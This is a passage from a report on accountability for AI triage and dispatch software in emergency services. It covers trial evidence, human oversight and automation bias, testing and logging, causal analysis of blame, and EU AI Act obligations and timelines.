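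Results with doctors are also changing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4. Its own 2026 study tested AI suggestions during spoken consultations, while doctors were still gathering information, and also found a sign of overreliance.

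Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 patients at a hospital in Istanbul to AI-supported triage or one of two standard methods. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI-supported triage than with one of the standard methods. Other hospitals should try to replicate such a large effect before anyone relies on it. The trial compared whole triage systems, so it cannot show how much the staff's judgement contributed.

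Evidence on dispatch itself is limited. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. Eleven of the others developed a model, but none of these models was tested on independent data from elsewhere.

Better software may also weaken human oversight. As a system errs less often, it becomes more reasonable for people to attend to something else, and Sterz and colleagues note that this can develop into "learned carelessness". In the Swedish trial, always following the advice would have raised accuracy from 68.3% to 72.2%, so the dispatchers' departures from it lowered accuracy overall. If this becomes typical, an ambulance service can no longer justify leaving the decision to a human by claiming that people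 generally improve on the software. It would have to show that they catch rare, terrible errors that don't show up in average accuracy.

### What a crisis does to judgement

A dispatcher cannot postpone a decision until she has more facts, as a planner often can, because the caller goes without an ambulance while she waits. Her information is worst in a disaster, when callers contradict each other, phone masts fail and nobody rings from the street that was hit hardest. People who must act on such information tend to settle on an early interpretation and stay with it. If software supplies that interpretation, it can serve as an anchor, and Sterz and colleagues explain that people then notice mainly the information that fits it. One remedy is to let people form their own view before they see the software's output, but this takes time that a dispatcher may not have.

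How well a person can check recommendations also depends on how many there are. Suppose a dispatcher needs 45 seconds to check each one properly. At 40 recommendations an hour, checking takes half her time. If a storm brings 120 an hour, she can check at most 80, even if she does nothing else. The remaining third would go through unchecked, at a time when unusual calls are especially likely. A service that tests its human check only during quiet periods will not discover this problem.

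Longo notes that automation can add to operators' load, because they must also watch the system, interpret its outputs and notice when it fails. London's control room staff had this problem in 1992, when unanswered exception messages scrolled off their screens. Some researchers propose measuring operators' heart rate or brain activity so that the machine can take over tasks when operators are overloaded. Longo warns that employers could later use such data to rank or discipline staff. Operators who no longer handle difficult cases may also lose the judgement those cases require.

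### The person nearest the machine

When a human check fails, the person who was supposed to make it is easy to find. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

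Elish's first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming human error.

The operators made mistakes, but they were also working with false information. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator showed this. Managers had kept the reactor running although a pipe had been causing trouble for weeks. As Elish argues, focusing on the operators leaves out the designers, managers and regulators who determined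 what the operators could see and do.

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He concludes from the research that people are mostly unable to correct algorithms reliably, so the rules do not provide the protection they are meant to. They also let vendors and policymakers shift the blame for an algorithm's errors to front-line staff, and give officials a false sense of security about adopting flawed software. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses software to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate, expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers would use their own discretion.

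Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch automated errors, and the Swedish dispatchers probably chose better with software than without it. But a city still falls into the trap Green describes if it relies on its dispatchers to catch errors without finding out how often they do.

Front-line staff can answer honestly and still fail to account for a decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a public employee who ranks job applicants with software that is unsuitable for the post. She does not know this because she was poorly trained, and her managers encourage her to use the software. When someone asks for her reasons, she truthfully replies that it seemed the best she could do in the time she had. Loi and Spielkamp argue that no reasonable person should accept this as a satisfactory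 account, and that blaming her would not produce one either.

### Control without approving every decision

Some philosophers define meaningful human control by two conditions that do not depend on who makes the final decision. In Longo's account, the tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. The tracing condition requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and their own part in its effects.

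The Swedish software can illustrate both conditions. Suppose an 82-year-old woman with a fever and a 50-year-old man with stomach pain are waiting for the one free ambulance. The software marks the woman as more urgent.

To judge tracking, an inquiry would first ask which facts the software used. The software works from the patient's age, the type of call, the answers to set questions and the notes staff type. If the man's wife has just called back to report that he fainted, and nobody has typed this in, the recommendation no longer responds to the facts.

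The inquiry would then ask about reasons. The software predicts four things: an abnormal finding when the crew arrives, transport with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. Spangler and colleagues combined these predictions into a score, with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. An ambulance service would have to decide whether the predictions and weights match its reasons for sending an ambulance. For example, it may think relieving severe pain is important in itself, but the score reflects this only indirectly, through the medicines a crew is likely to give.

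In the Swedish case, tracing why the woman came first would be fairly easy, because the researchers who built the tool published its weights and source code. If a company had sold the tool and kept the weights secret, nobody at the ambulance service could explain her ranking.

This definition and the usual defence can lead to different verdicts. An earthquake alert issued without human approval could satisfy both conditions if its designers chose defensible thresholds and understood the consequences. A dispatch system in which a human approves every recommendation could still fail both.

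Tracking is difficult to apply when responsible people have conflicting reasons. If a fire chief wants to keep an ambulance in reserve and a dispatcher wants to send it to the patient on the line, the definition of tracking does not specify whose reason should prevail. Tracing may also be too easy to satisfy, since an engineer could understand a system perfectly even if no council could summon them. Longo reports that some scholars therefore want to add contestability, meaning that operators, public bodies and the people affected can challenge the system's data, goals and errors.

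### Answering over time

Longo thinks that equating responsibility with control is unrealistic, because it assumes an operator who always knows what is happening and can always intervene. He draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares moral agency to taking part in traffic, where drivers do not deliberate over every movement. On this view, people can be responsible if they can generally recognise relevant reasons, respond to them as their role requires, and answer for their conduct when others praise, blame or correct them. Longo calls this capacity in operators "response-ability".

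For the call about the boy, this would mean that the screen shows the dispatcher evidence against the recommendation, such as "stiff neck mentioned but not scored", and a reminder that she is now the one deciding who gets an ambulance. The record for the later review would include the reasons available to her at the time as well as the outcome.

If the boy died, reviewers would try to establish what kind of failure it was. The dispatcher may have been overloaded or poorly trained, in which case she needs help and the centre needs to change her working conditions. She may have ignored a clear rule without an excuse, which could justify discipline. Or she may have reasonably disagreed with a rule that sends feverish children to the nurse line, in which case the reviewers should reconsider the rule.

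This standard is more realistic for someone who receives 120 recommendations an hour. But it relies on the employer to review calls honestly and thoroughly, and Seattle did not even record how long diverted patients waited for an ambulance. A careless employer could also use the standard to excuse preventable deaths as opportunities to learn. Good reviews may protect the next child with meningitis, but they can't help the child whose call is being reviewed, so the dispatcher still needs to be able to reject a recommendation during the call.

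### What makes an override real

A dispatcher needs the authority to send an ambulance on her own judgement, without asking a supervisor and without the software returning the call to the nurses' queue. She also needs time to check the software's recommendation. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, the service should have enough staff to allow for it on its busiest nights. If it cannot afford enough staff, it should state in advance which recommendations nobody will check and name the manager who will answer for them.

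The information on her screen has to be short enough to use in the time she has. A full account of how a neural network reached its rating would be useless in eight seconds. Two short lines might be enough, one listing the symptoms the software registered and the other the kinds of call it often gets wrong.

Rejecting recommendations also takes practice. A dispatcher who has never rejected one may find it hard to do so when a life is at stake. Green notes that people's skills can deteriorate when machines take over part of a task. Sterz and colleagues report that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at identifying them later. A centre could mix wrong recommendations into its training calls and count how many the dispatchers catch.

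Finally, overriding the system should not bring the dispatcher extra work or blame. Seattle does not penalise dispatchers for ignoring a prompt, but a centre can discourage overrides without meaning to. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may let a bad output stand if they have to file a report whenever they overrule the system. The dispatcher may also expect more blame for an override. If she accepts the callback and the boy dies, she can say that she followed the system, but if she sends the last ambulance and another patient dies waiting for it, the decision will look like hers alone. A centre can reduce this imbalance by asking for a one-line reason in a random sample of calls, whether the dispatcher accepted or rejected the recommendation, and by judging both choices on what she could have known at the time.

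## What must be tested, recorded and investigated?

A dispatcher's reason for rejecting a recommendation is useful only if someone keeps it with the other facts about the call and later reads it. An inquiry depends on many such facts, which people have to collect before they know anything will go wrong. If nobody in the jaw-pain case tested the software on heart attacks before the city signed the contract, an investigator can learn only that the city bought it without knowing how well it recognized them. Suppose the city could go back a year, to when it was still deciding whether to buy the software.

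### Before the first live call

The city must first decide who is accountable for each decision. Many organisations use the RACI scheme, in which several people can work on a task but only one is accountable for it, as *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) explains. Here the medical director might be accountable for the limits on errors, the fire chief for the decision to switch the software on, and a named executive at the developer for the release of each new version. Longo adds that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority. For example, a dispatch manager cannot sensibly answer for a model that only the developer can change.

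The medical director then writes down what the software is for. "Better triage" is too vague, since almost any result would count as success. "Identify callers who can safely see a doctor the next day" is specific enough that the software can fail to do it. It also determines what to measure, namely what happened to the callers the software would have told to wait. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes Cobbe and colleagues' "reviewability" framework, under which an organisation keeps such records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating it.

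The best test material is the city's recorded calls, together with what hospitals later found. Acted calls are a poor substitute. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) cites a study in which software recognised emotions with 63% accuracy in laboratory recordings but 45.6% in real emergency calls.

The city should also check calibration. None of the 11 model-development studies in Lee and colleagues' review of dispatch software did so. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the callers it gives a 10% risk are seriously ill. Suppose the city lets callers wait when their estimated risk is below 1%, but the true risk in that group is 4%. The software might still rank callers in the right order, but the city would be telling at least four times as many seriously ill people to wait as it expected.

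Average results can hide poor performance for some callers. Galbraith and colleagues cite a test of five commercial speech recognisers, whose average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. On Jamaican Patois, a large version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 89%, while a smaller version that researchers trained on Patois recordings had an error rate of 30%. Current systems probably do better, but an emergency service can only find out how much better by testing them on local calls. Lee and colleagues also list speech impairments, background noise, distress and the caller's age as possible causes of error.

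Galbraith and colleagues cite research on language and stress to argue that frightened Caribbean callers tend to shift from standard English towards creole. Speech recognition may therefore be least accurate in the most serious calls. They propose moving a call up the queue for a dispatcher when the transcript has a low confidence score and the voice sounds distressed. Because some people report disasters calmly, their design also scores the content, so "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" (children are trapped in the fire) ranks above a report of a pothole whatever the caller's tone. The design makes good use of a known weakness in speech recognition, but they have not yet tested it on Caribbean emergency calls.

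Human call-takers struggle with some of the same calls as the software, so the city should compare their performance separately for each group. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that language barriers delayed the recognition of cardiac arrest by 18 seconds and the start of CPR instructions by 44 seconds.

Such comparisons are difficult because serious emergencies are rare. In an English study, *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, call handlers recognised 134 of the 184 cardiac arrests among 39,136 ambulance dispatches, or 73%. Even with that many calls, the true rate could plausibly be between 66% and 79%. If one caller in ten had a particular accent, that group would include only about 18 arrests. Software that caught 15 of them would score 83%, but its true rate could be between 59% and 96%.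 One city can't make the comparison reliably with a year of its own calls, so it would have to pool recordings with other cities or acknowledge that it doesn't know the answer.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

A developer's claim that its software is 97% accurate means very little for rare emergencies. Copenhagen's software processed 169,049 calls, and 1,110 of them (about one in 150) concerned a cardiac arrest. The table compares the software with the city's dispatchers and with an imaginary program that never reports a cardiac arrest. The table's counts are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded rates that Blomberg and colleagues published.

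| | Program that never reports an arrest | Dispatchers | Copenhagen software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests caught | 0 | 860 | 944 |
| Arrests missed | 1,110 | 250 | 166 |
| False alarms | 0 | 670 | 4,370 |
| Share of alarms that were right | No alarms | 56% | 18% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% |

The imaginary program misses every patient, yet its accuracy is two percentage points higher than the real software's. Accuracy counts a missed cardiac arrest and a needless alert as one error each, and far more calls can produce a needless alert because most don't concern an arrest. The software correctly raised no alert on 97.4% of the calls that did not concern an arrest, but the other 2.6% amounted to almost four times the number of arrests.

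The city therefore needs separate limits for missed emergencies and false alarms. In one study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, a model classified 60.8% of cases correctly, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. The model did better because it rated fewer cases too high, but it rated 8.1% too low, compared with the specialists' 6.7%. That difference would mean 140 more underrated patients in every 10,000. The medical director might decide that at most one in 1,000 callers told to wait may turn out to need emergency treatment that night, and that needless ambulance trips may rise by at most 3%. Statistics alone can't determine these limits, because setting them means weighing one patient's risk against another's.

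The city should also decide in advance what will happen if the software fails its test, because a test protects callers only if a bad result can delay or stop the launch. Copenhagen's ambulance service put its software into daily use even though the trial had found no significant benefit, according to *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*. The service may have had good reasons, such as a plan to train dispatchers better.

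At least some of the people who assess a system should have nothing to lose from a bad result, though insiders know things that outsiders would miss. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, by Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, examined the Copenhagen software using European guidelines for trustworthy AI. Two of the co-authors, Blomberg and Christensen, had also worked on the trial.

### What the public should know, and what happens during an outage

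Before launch, the city should publish the software's purpose, its error limits, the test results for each group of callers and the names of the people who are responsible for each decision. Callers could use this information to learn which words bring an ambulance, and then exaggerate. The city can reduce that risk by publishing error rates but not the weight the software gives each answer.

It also needs a plan for running without the software. In the Copenhagen trial, the servers were too small, and the software failed to process a quarter of the 226,130 calls. This did little harm, because dispatchers were used to working without the software. After two years of daily use, a dispatcher might take the absence of an alert as a sign that nobody was in cardiac arrest. The screen must therefore show when the software isn't processing a call, and staff should regularly practise without it.

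Disasters are a harder test because they can cut the connection to the developer's servers just as calls surge. Galbraith and colleagues note that Hurricane Maria knocked out 95% of Puerto Rico's mobile phone towers. They designed their system to run without the internet on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer that fits in one hand.

### The record of one decision

Once the software is live, the city should keep a record of every recommendation. The entries below are invented for the jaw-pain call.

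| Field | Entry | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Feels sick, jaw aches"; sweating not asked about | Whether the software missed a symptom or nobody asked |
| Model version | 4.2, installed 3 March | Which version to run again |
| Output | Low urgency, see a doctor in the morning | What the software recommended |
| Confidence | 61%, based on 14 similar calls | Whether there was reason for doubt |
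| What the call-taker saw | "Low urgency", without the confidence | Whether the call-taker could have known of that doubt |
| Action | Accepted after 4 seconds | Whether there was time for a check |
| Reason for override | None, as the call-taker accepted | Why people depart from the software, when they do |
| Outcome | Died of a heart attack before morning | Whether the recommendation was safe |

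It is easy to forget to record what the call-taker saw. Without that record, an investigator who found the 61% in the log might blame the call-taker for ignoring it, even though it never appeared on the screen.

The outcome is the hardest field to fill in, because the worst errors can leave very little evidence. An ambulance crew measures a patient's pulse and blood pressure, but nobody takes these measurements when a caller is told to wait. The Swedish trial by Spangler and colleagues included only patients whom nurses had already judged to need an ambulance, yet each of the crews' vital signs was missing for 11% to 14% of patients. The city could search hospital and death records for everyone told to wait, and telephone a random sample of them after three days. Seattle had no outcome measures to share and could not say whether its prompts were helping anyone.

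These records contain intimate details about people in distress, some of whom did not make the call themselves. Lee and colleagues want rules on who may see them and how long a service may keep them. The city must also stop managers from using the records to rank call-takers by speed, or staff will learn to accept recommendations faster.

### Drift and the authority to switch off

Software that passed its tests can get worse without anyone changing it, a problem engineers call drift. A new virus may bring unfamiliar symptoms, or a revised questionnaire may lead call-takers to type different words. In the Swedish trial, a committee watched for drift by comparing the software's risk scores with patients' vital signs, which were measured later. The committee suspected a decline early on, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data. They updated it again when a second region joined.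 Spangler and colleagues found no steady decline over almost four years, but this doesn't show whether retraining prevented a decline or the early suspicion was mistaken.

They also checked whether the scores treated groups of patients differently. Age and sex added no information about how ill a patient was beyond what the score already gave. The type of call did add information for two of the 41 types, fever and difficulty breathing, so the score was missing something in those cases. An ambulance service that checked only age and sex would not have found this.

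The city in the jaw-pain example could monitor a simpler number, such as how many callers who were told to wait are admitted to intensive care within three days. Suppose the average is four a month and there are eleven in one month. If these cases occur independently, chance alone would produce eleven or more about once in 350 months. A doctor should then read the eleven records that week rather than wait for an annual review.

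Someone must also have the authority to act on what the doctor finds. The duty supervisor should be able to suspend the software at any hour without asking the developer or the fire chief. Only the medical director should be able to restart it, after stating in writing what has changed. Suspending useful software over a false alarm could also harm patients, but that risk is tolerable if the staff have practised working without the software.

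### After a death

If the man with the aching jaw dies anyway, someone has to notice that the software was involved. The crew that finds him in the morning may not know that his wife called the night before, and the call-taker may never hear that he died. The city therefore needs a reporting line where crews, hospital doctors, call-takers and families can report near misses as well as deaths. When a report arrives, staff should preserve the record and a working copy of the software version used on the call before the developer updates anything. They should also search for other recent callers with jaw pain whom the software told to wait, and phone them that day.

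Civil aviation offers a model for investigating failures. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame. Courts and regulators can still pursue those at fault in separate proceedings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and its conclusions about the cause are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a scheme run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, unless the violations involved an accident or a crime.

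Emergency services usually improvise their investigations. After London's dispatch system failed, the health authority that oversaw the ambulance service commissioned the inquiry. Los Angeles County hired consultants, whose review left out the false alert. The investigators may also decide who loses their job, which gives call-takers good reason to say as little as possible. Routine learning suffers as well. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, dispatchers said heavy workloads left them less able to discuss difficult calls afterwards.

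A city could follow aviation's example by having a body outside the fire department investigate the causes of an incident. This body would have the power to question the developer, and the city would promise that nobody will use its staff interviews for discipline. A second body would deal with misconduct, using the decision records but not the interviews. Staff could then speak frankly, while a manager who ignored a written warning could still be disciplined. The investigators should also alert every other city that uses the same version of the system.

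An investigation that prevents future deaths may still neglect the widow. She should be told, without having to ask, that software rated her call. A named person should explain the findings, answer her questions and tell her how to challenge them. Longo warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive an explanation but have nobody who can review the decision or put anything right. He also cites research suggesting that marginalised groups may need intermediaries to contest decisions for them. A grieving person who speaks little English very likely would.

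### Would the ambulance have come but for the prompt?

The widow, the fire chief and the developer all have reason to ask this. Kacianka and colleagues propose to answer such questions with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe which variables depend on which others. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and an equation determines the value of each of the others.

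The jaw-pain call needs three variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- P: the "low urgency" prompt appears
- W: the call-taker tells the caller to wait
- A: an ambulance goes

Suppose that this call-taker always follows the prompt, and that an ambulance goes unless the call-taker tells the caller to wait:

W = P

A = 1 − W

On the night, P was 1, so W was 1 and A was 0. To answer the question, an investigator sets P to 0 and recalculates W and A using the same two equations. W becomes 0 and A becomes 1, so the ambulance would have come.

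The answer depends on whether the first equation is true, because the call-taker might have told the caller to wait anyway. Comparing calls with and without prompts could mislead, because a caller who plays down the symptoms makes a prompt more likely and also reassures the call-taker directly. Hiding some prompts at random removes this problem. In every 100 shortages with the advice, the Swedish dispatchers followed it about 81 times, and the trial's control group suggests that they would have made the same choice without it about 54 times. If the advice never put dispatchers off a choice they would otherwise have made, it changed their decision in the remaining 27 cases, a third of the 81. With similar figures, someone investigating a single death could estimate a one in three chance that the advice changed the decision, but couldn't be certain whether it did.

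The but-for test fails altogether when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the centre also has a written rule, R, against sending an ambulance for jaw pain without chest pain. Either the prompt or the rule is now enough for the call-taker to tell the caller to wait, so W is 1 whenever P or R is 1.

| | Prompt, P | Rule, R | Does an ambulance go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | No |
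| Without the prompt | 0 | 1 | No |
| Without the rule | 1 | 0 | No |
| Without either | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The developer can truthfully claim that the man would have died even without its prompt, and whoever wrote the rule can claim the same about the rule. An inquiry that accepted both defences would conclude that neither the prompt nor the rule mattered, although removing both would have brought an ambulance. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose work on causation Kacianka and colleagues draw on, developed a more permissive test. An investigator may first switch off the rule and then ask whether the prompt makes a difference. With the rule off, the prompt does make a difference, so it counts as a cause, and the rule counts as one by the same reasoning. Both the developer and the rule's author therefore have something to explain, though the test does not show how to divide the blame between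 them.

Exact times can sometimes show whether the prompt caused the advice. If the call-taker began advising the woman to wait before the prompt appeared, the prompt did not cause that advice, even though it would have been enough by itself. Drawing the model before the launch therefore helps the city decide what to log, in this case the time of each event and the protocol in force. It can also show what to leave out. Kacianka and colleagues give the example of a car's colour, which presumably had no bearing on a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber.

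In that crash, Uber's developers had disabled the car's emergency braking, and the safety driver did not notice the pedestrian. The diagram alone can't show how much each contributed. Kacianka and colleagues conclude that Uber was accountable, because everything else in their model depended on it. But if they had added the officials who allowed such tests on public roads, Uber's part would have depended on those officials. The researchers acknowledge that such models are subjective, but an opponent can see exactly which arrow or equation to dispute.

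### Can an explanation shift the blame?

Suppose the developer adds a feature that explains each rating. For the jaw-pain call, it produces the line "Sweating would have raised the urgency to 'send an ambulance'." The widow remembers that her husband was sweating. She may believe that he died because she didn't mention it, even though the call-taker never asked and the developer chose how much weight to give sweating.

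Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn about this effect in post-hoc explanations, which account for an opaque model's decision after it is made. An explanation of what would have changed the result can suggest that the affected person was in control. It can also make the software look like an agent with its own reasons, and people tend to blame agents for acting on bad reasons. The developer chooses which explanations people see, so it could use them to draw attention away from itself. The understanding people gain from an explanation may also be false. For example, highlighting the parts of an image that a model relied on does not show what the model did with them.

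*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested part of this argument in three studies with 1,153 people. Simple explanations did not change how much participants blamed the AI system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, citing race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI system. These results are evidence against the fear that an explanation alone makes the AI system a scapegoat, and they suggest that a revealing explanation can direct blame towards people. The studies did not measure blame of the person affected, so the worry raised by the widow's case remains plausible but untested.

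The 2022 paper recommends choosing models that people can understand directly over opaque ones with explanations added later, and testing any explanations on the people who will receive them. The city could also explain its own decision to the widow by telling her, "Our questions did not cover sweating, and the medical director approved them in March." That is as true as the software's explanation, and it identifies a decision that someone can defend or correct.

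### When a log proves only that someone clicked

Longo is similarly concerned that organisations turn principles such as human control into audit trails and checklists, which can demonstrate control on paper without supporting anyone's judgement. A log may record that an operator approved a category but omit how uncertain the category was. If the patient dies, the log then makes the operator appear responsible.

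Adding more fields doesn't necessarily help. If call-takers must type a reason for every override, many will soon type "clinical judgement" every time, and the city would learn nothing from the reasons even though the records were complete.

The same log can also show when call-takers are approving decisions without exercising judgement. If a proper check takes 45 seconds and call-takers usually accept within four, most approvals are not properly checked. A reviewer from outside the dispatch centre could listen to 50 random calls a month, including ones that ended well, and assess whether the call-taker had the time and information to disagree. Longo also describes proposals for tamper-evident logs, which would reveal any later alteration but not whether the organisation had recorded the right information in the first place.

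### Which of these measures are known to work?

Testing has the strongest evidence, though it is indirect. Studies have repeatedly found that the accuracy of speech recognition varies between groups of speakers and that laboratory results don't carry over to real calls, so a local test can find real faults. It is unknown whether cities that test lose fewer patients. The two randomised trials of dispatch software compared advice with no advice, and neither tested whether naming an owner, keeping a decision record or having an off switch saves lives.

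The Swedish dispatchers barely reacted to the software's confidence, which is some evidence against displaying it. But this doesn't justify leaving confidence out of the record, since investigators have more time to use it. Aviation has become far safer under its system of separate investigations, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and nobody can say how much the investigations contributed. Flying is also more standardised than answering 911 calls.

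The case for named owners, written purposes and public disclosure rests on reasoning rather than trial evidence. These measures cost little, and without them nobody can be sure whom to question, so a city has no good reason to wait for a trial before adopting them. More expensive measures deserve a trial. The city could hide the software's prompts in a random tenth of calls during the first year of use and compare patient outcomes. It would learn whether the software helps, and if someone died after a prompt, an investigator would have local figures for how often prompts change a call-taker's mind.

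## What does the law require, and who pays?

Few laws require an American city to test its triage software, record what it recommends or tell callers about it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will require emergency services and their suppliers to do much of this. As in product-safety law, developers of more dangerous systems have to do more before selling them.

### Which emergency systems does the AI Act cover?

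Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. One entry covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritize those dispatches, or triage emergency patients (quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*).

A system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that listens to a live call and helps the call-taker notice signs of a life-threatening emergency. Seattle's prompts would very probably count as high-risk in a European city, because they separate callers who can wait from those who can't.

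The Commission excludes from the list software that only transcribes emergency calls, even if it picks out keywords, because it does not evaluate or classify the calls. This is a weak point, since a mistake in the transcript can still mislead whoever classifies the call. The Commission also excludes software that forecasts floods, fires or seismic activity, unless it triggers or recommends a dispatch, so Google's earthquake alerts would probably not be subject to these duties. The Act does not cover military systems such as Maven at all.

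These boundaries could still change. The European Commission published its guidelines on high-risk systems as a draft in May 2026 (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*), and only courts can give binding interpretations of the Act.

### What must the developer and the deployer do?

The Act calls the developer the "provider" and gives it different duties from the deployer, such as a city or an ambulance company.

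| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
| Logging | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Assessment | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |
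| Incidents | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Tell the developer at once, then the authorities |
| Explanation | Supply instructions and describe known limits | Tell people that it uses the system, and explain the system's role if they ask |

The developer must put its name on the system or its documents, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. This makes it easier for an injured caller to identify whom to sue. The developer of emergency-call software usually checks its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

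If the deployer's duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* had applied in Seattle, the city, as a public authority, could not have used a high-risk system that was missing from the EU's database, so residents would not have had to learn of the system from a newspaper. The city would also have had to tell callers that it used the system. If it had reason to think the system presented a risk, it would have had to suspend its use and inform the authorities.

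The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. An injured person generally has three years to bring a product liability claim in the EU, and may take most of the first year to learn that software was involved. A city could delete its logs after seven months, comply with the Act, and still leave the claimant without the most useful evidence.

Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights, according to Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. They may now reuse parts of a data protection assessment. That will save work, but an assessment written to protect callers' privacy may not address the risk that the system will miss a heart attack.

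Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* says that a serious incident includes a death to which the system contributed only indirectly. The developer has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if the system may have caused a death, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, under the European Commission's *Article 73*. But these deadlines achieve little if nobody connects a death at home with an emergency call made the night before.

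People seriously affected by a decision may ask the deployer what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text of this right. The Austrian ministry guide *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025) notes that people often need such an explanation before they can claim compensation. But the right belongs to the person subject to the decision, who in the jaw-pain case is dead, and the text does not make clear whether his widow could use it. She could at least complain to the supervising authority, since anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may do so, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*.

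### What if there is no time to check the system?

Suppose a flood cuts off a region, and the civil protection agency wants to use new software that has not completed its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A national authority can authorise its use for a limited period to protect life and health (the provision is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*). If lives are in imminent danger, the agency can use the software immediately and request authorisation during or after use. The European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies the exception by the need to make new technology available quickly.

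The exception lets the agency complete the paperwork later, but the system must still be safe. If the authority refuses authorisation, the agency must stop using the software immediately and discard its outputs. This prevents anyone from relying on the outputs again, but an inquiry into a flood victim's death would need them. The agency should therefore seal a copy for investigators, if the authority allows it.

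### Which dates apply in December 2026?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act. The Council approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and it took effect on 27 July. The law's text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

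| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products sold or first used after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |
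| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already in use before December 2027, such as triage software that a city buys and deploys now, is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly or, if it is intended for public authorities, until August 2030. A private ambulance company might argue that the 2030 deadline does not apply to its software. Cities can cover the period before the duties apply, and any software that remains exempt, by writing the same duties into their contracts.

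The right to an explanation began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the general start date. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not start until December 2027, so a city asked for an explanation this month could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

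### Who can recover damages in Europe?

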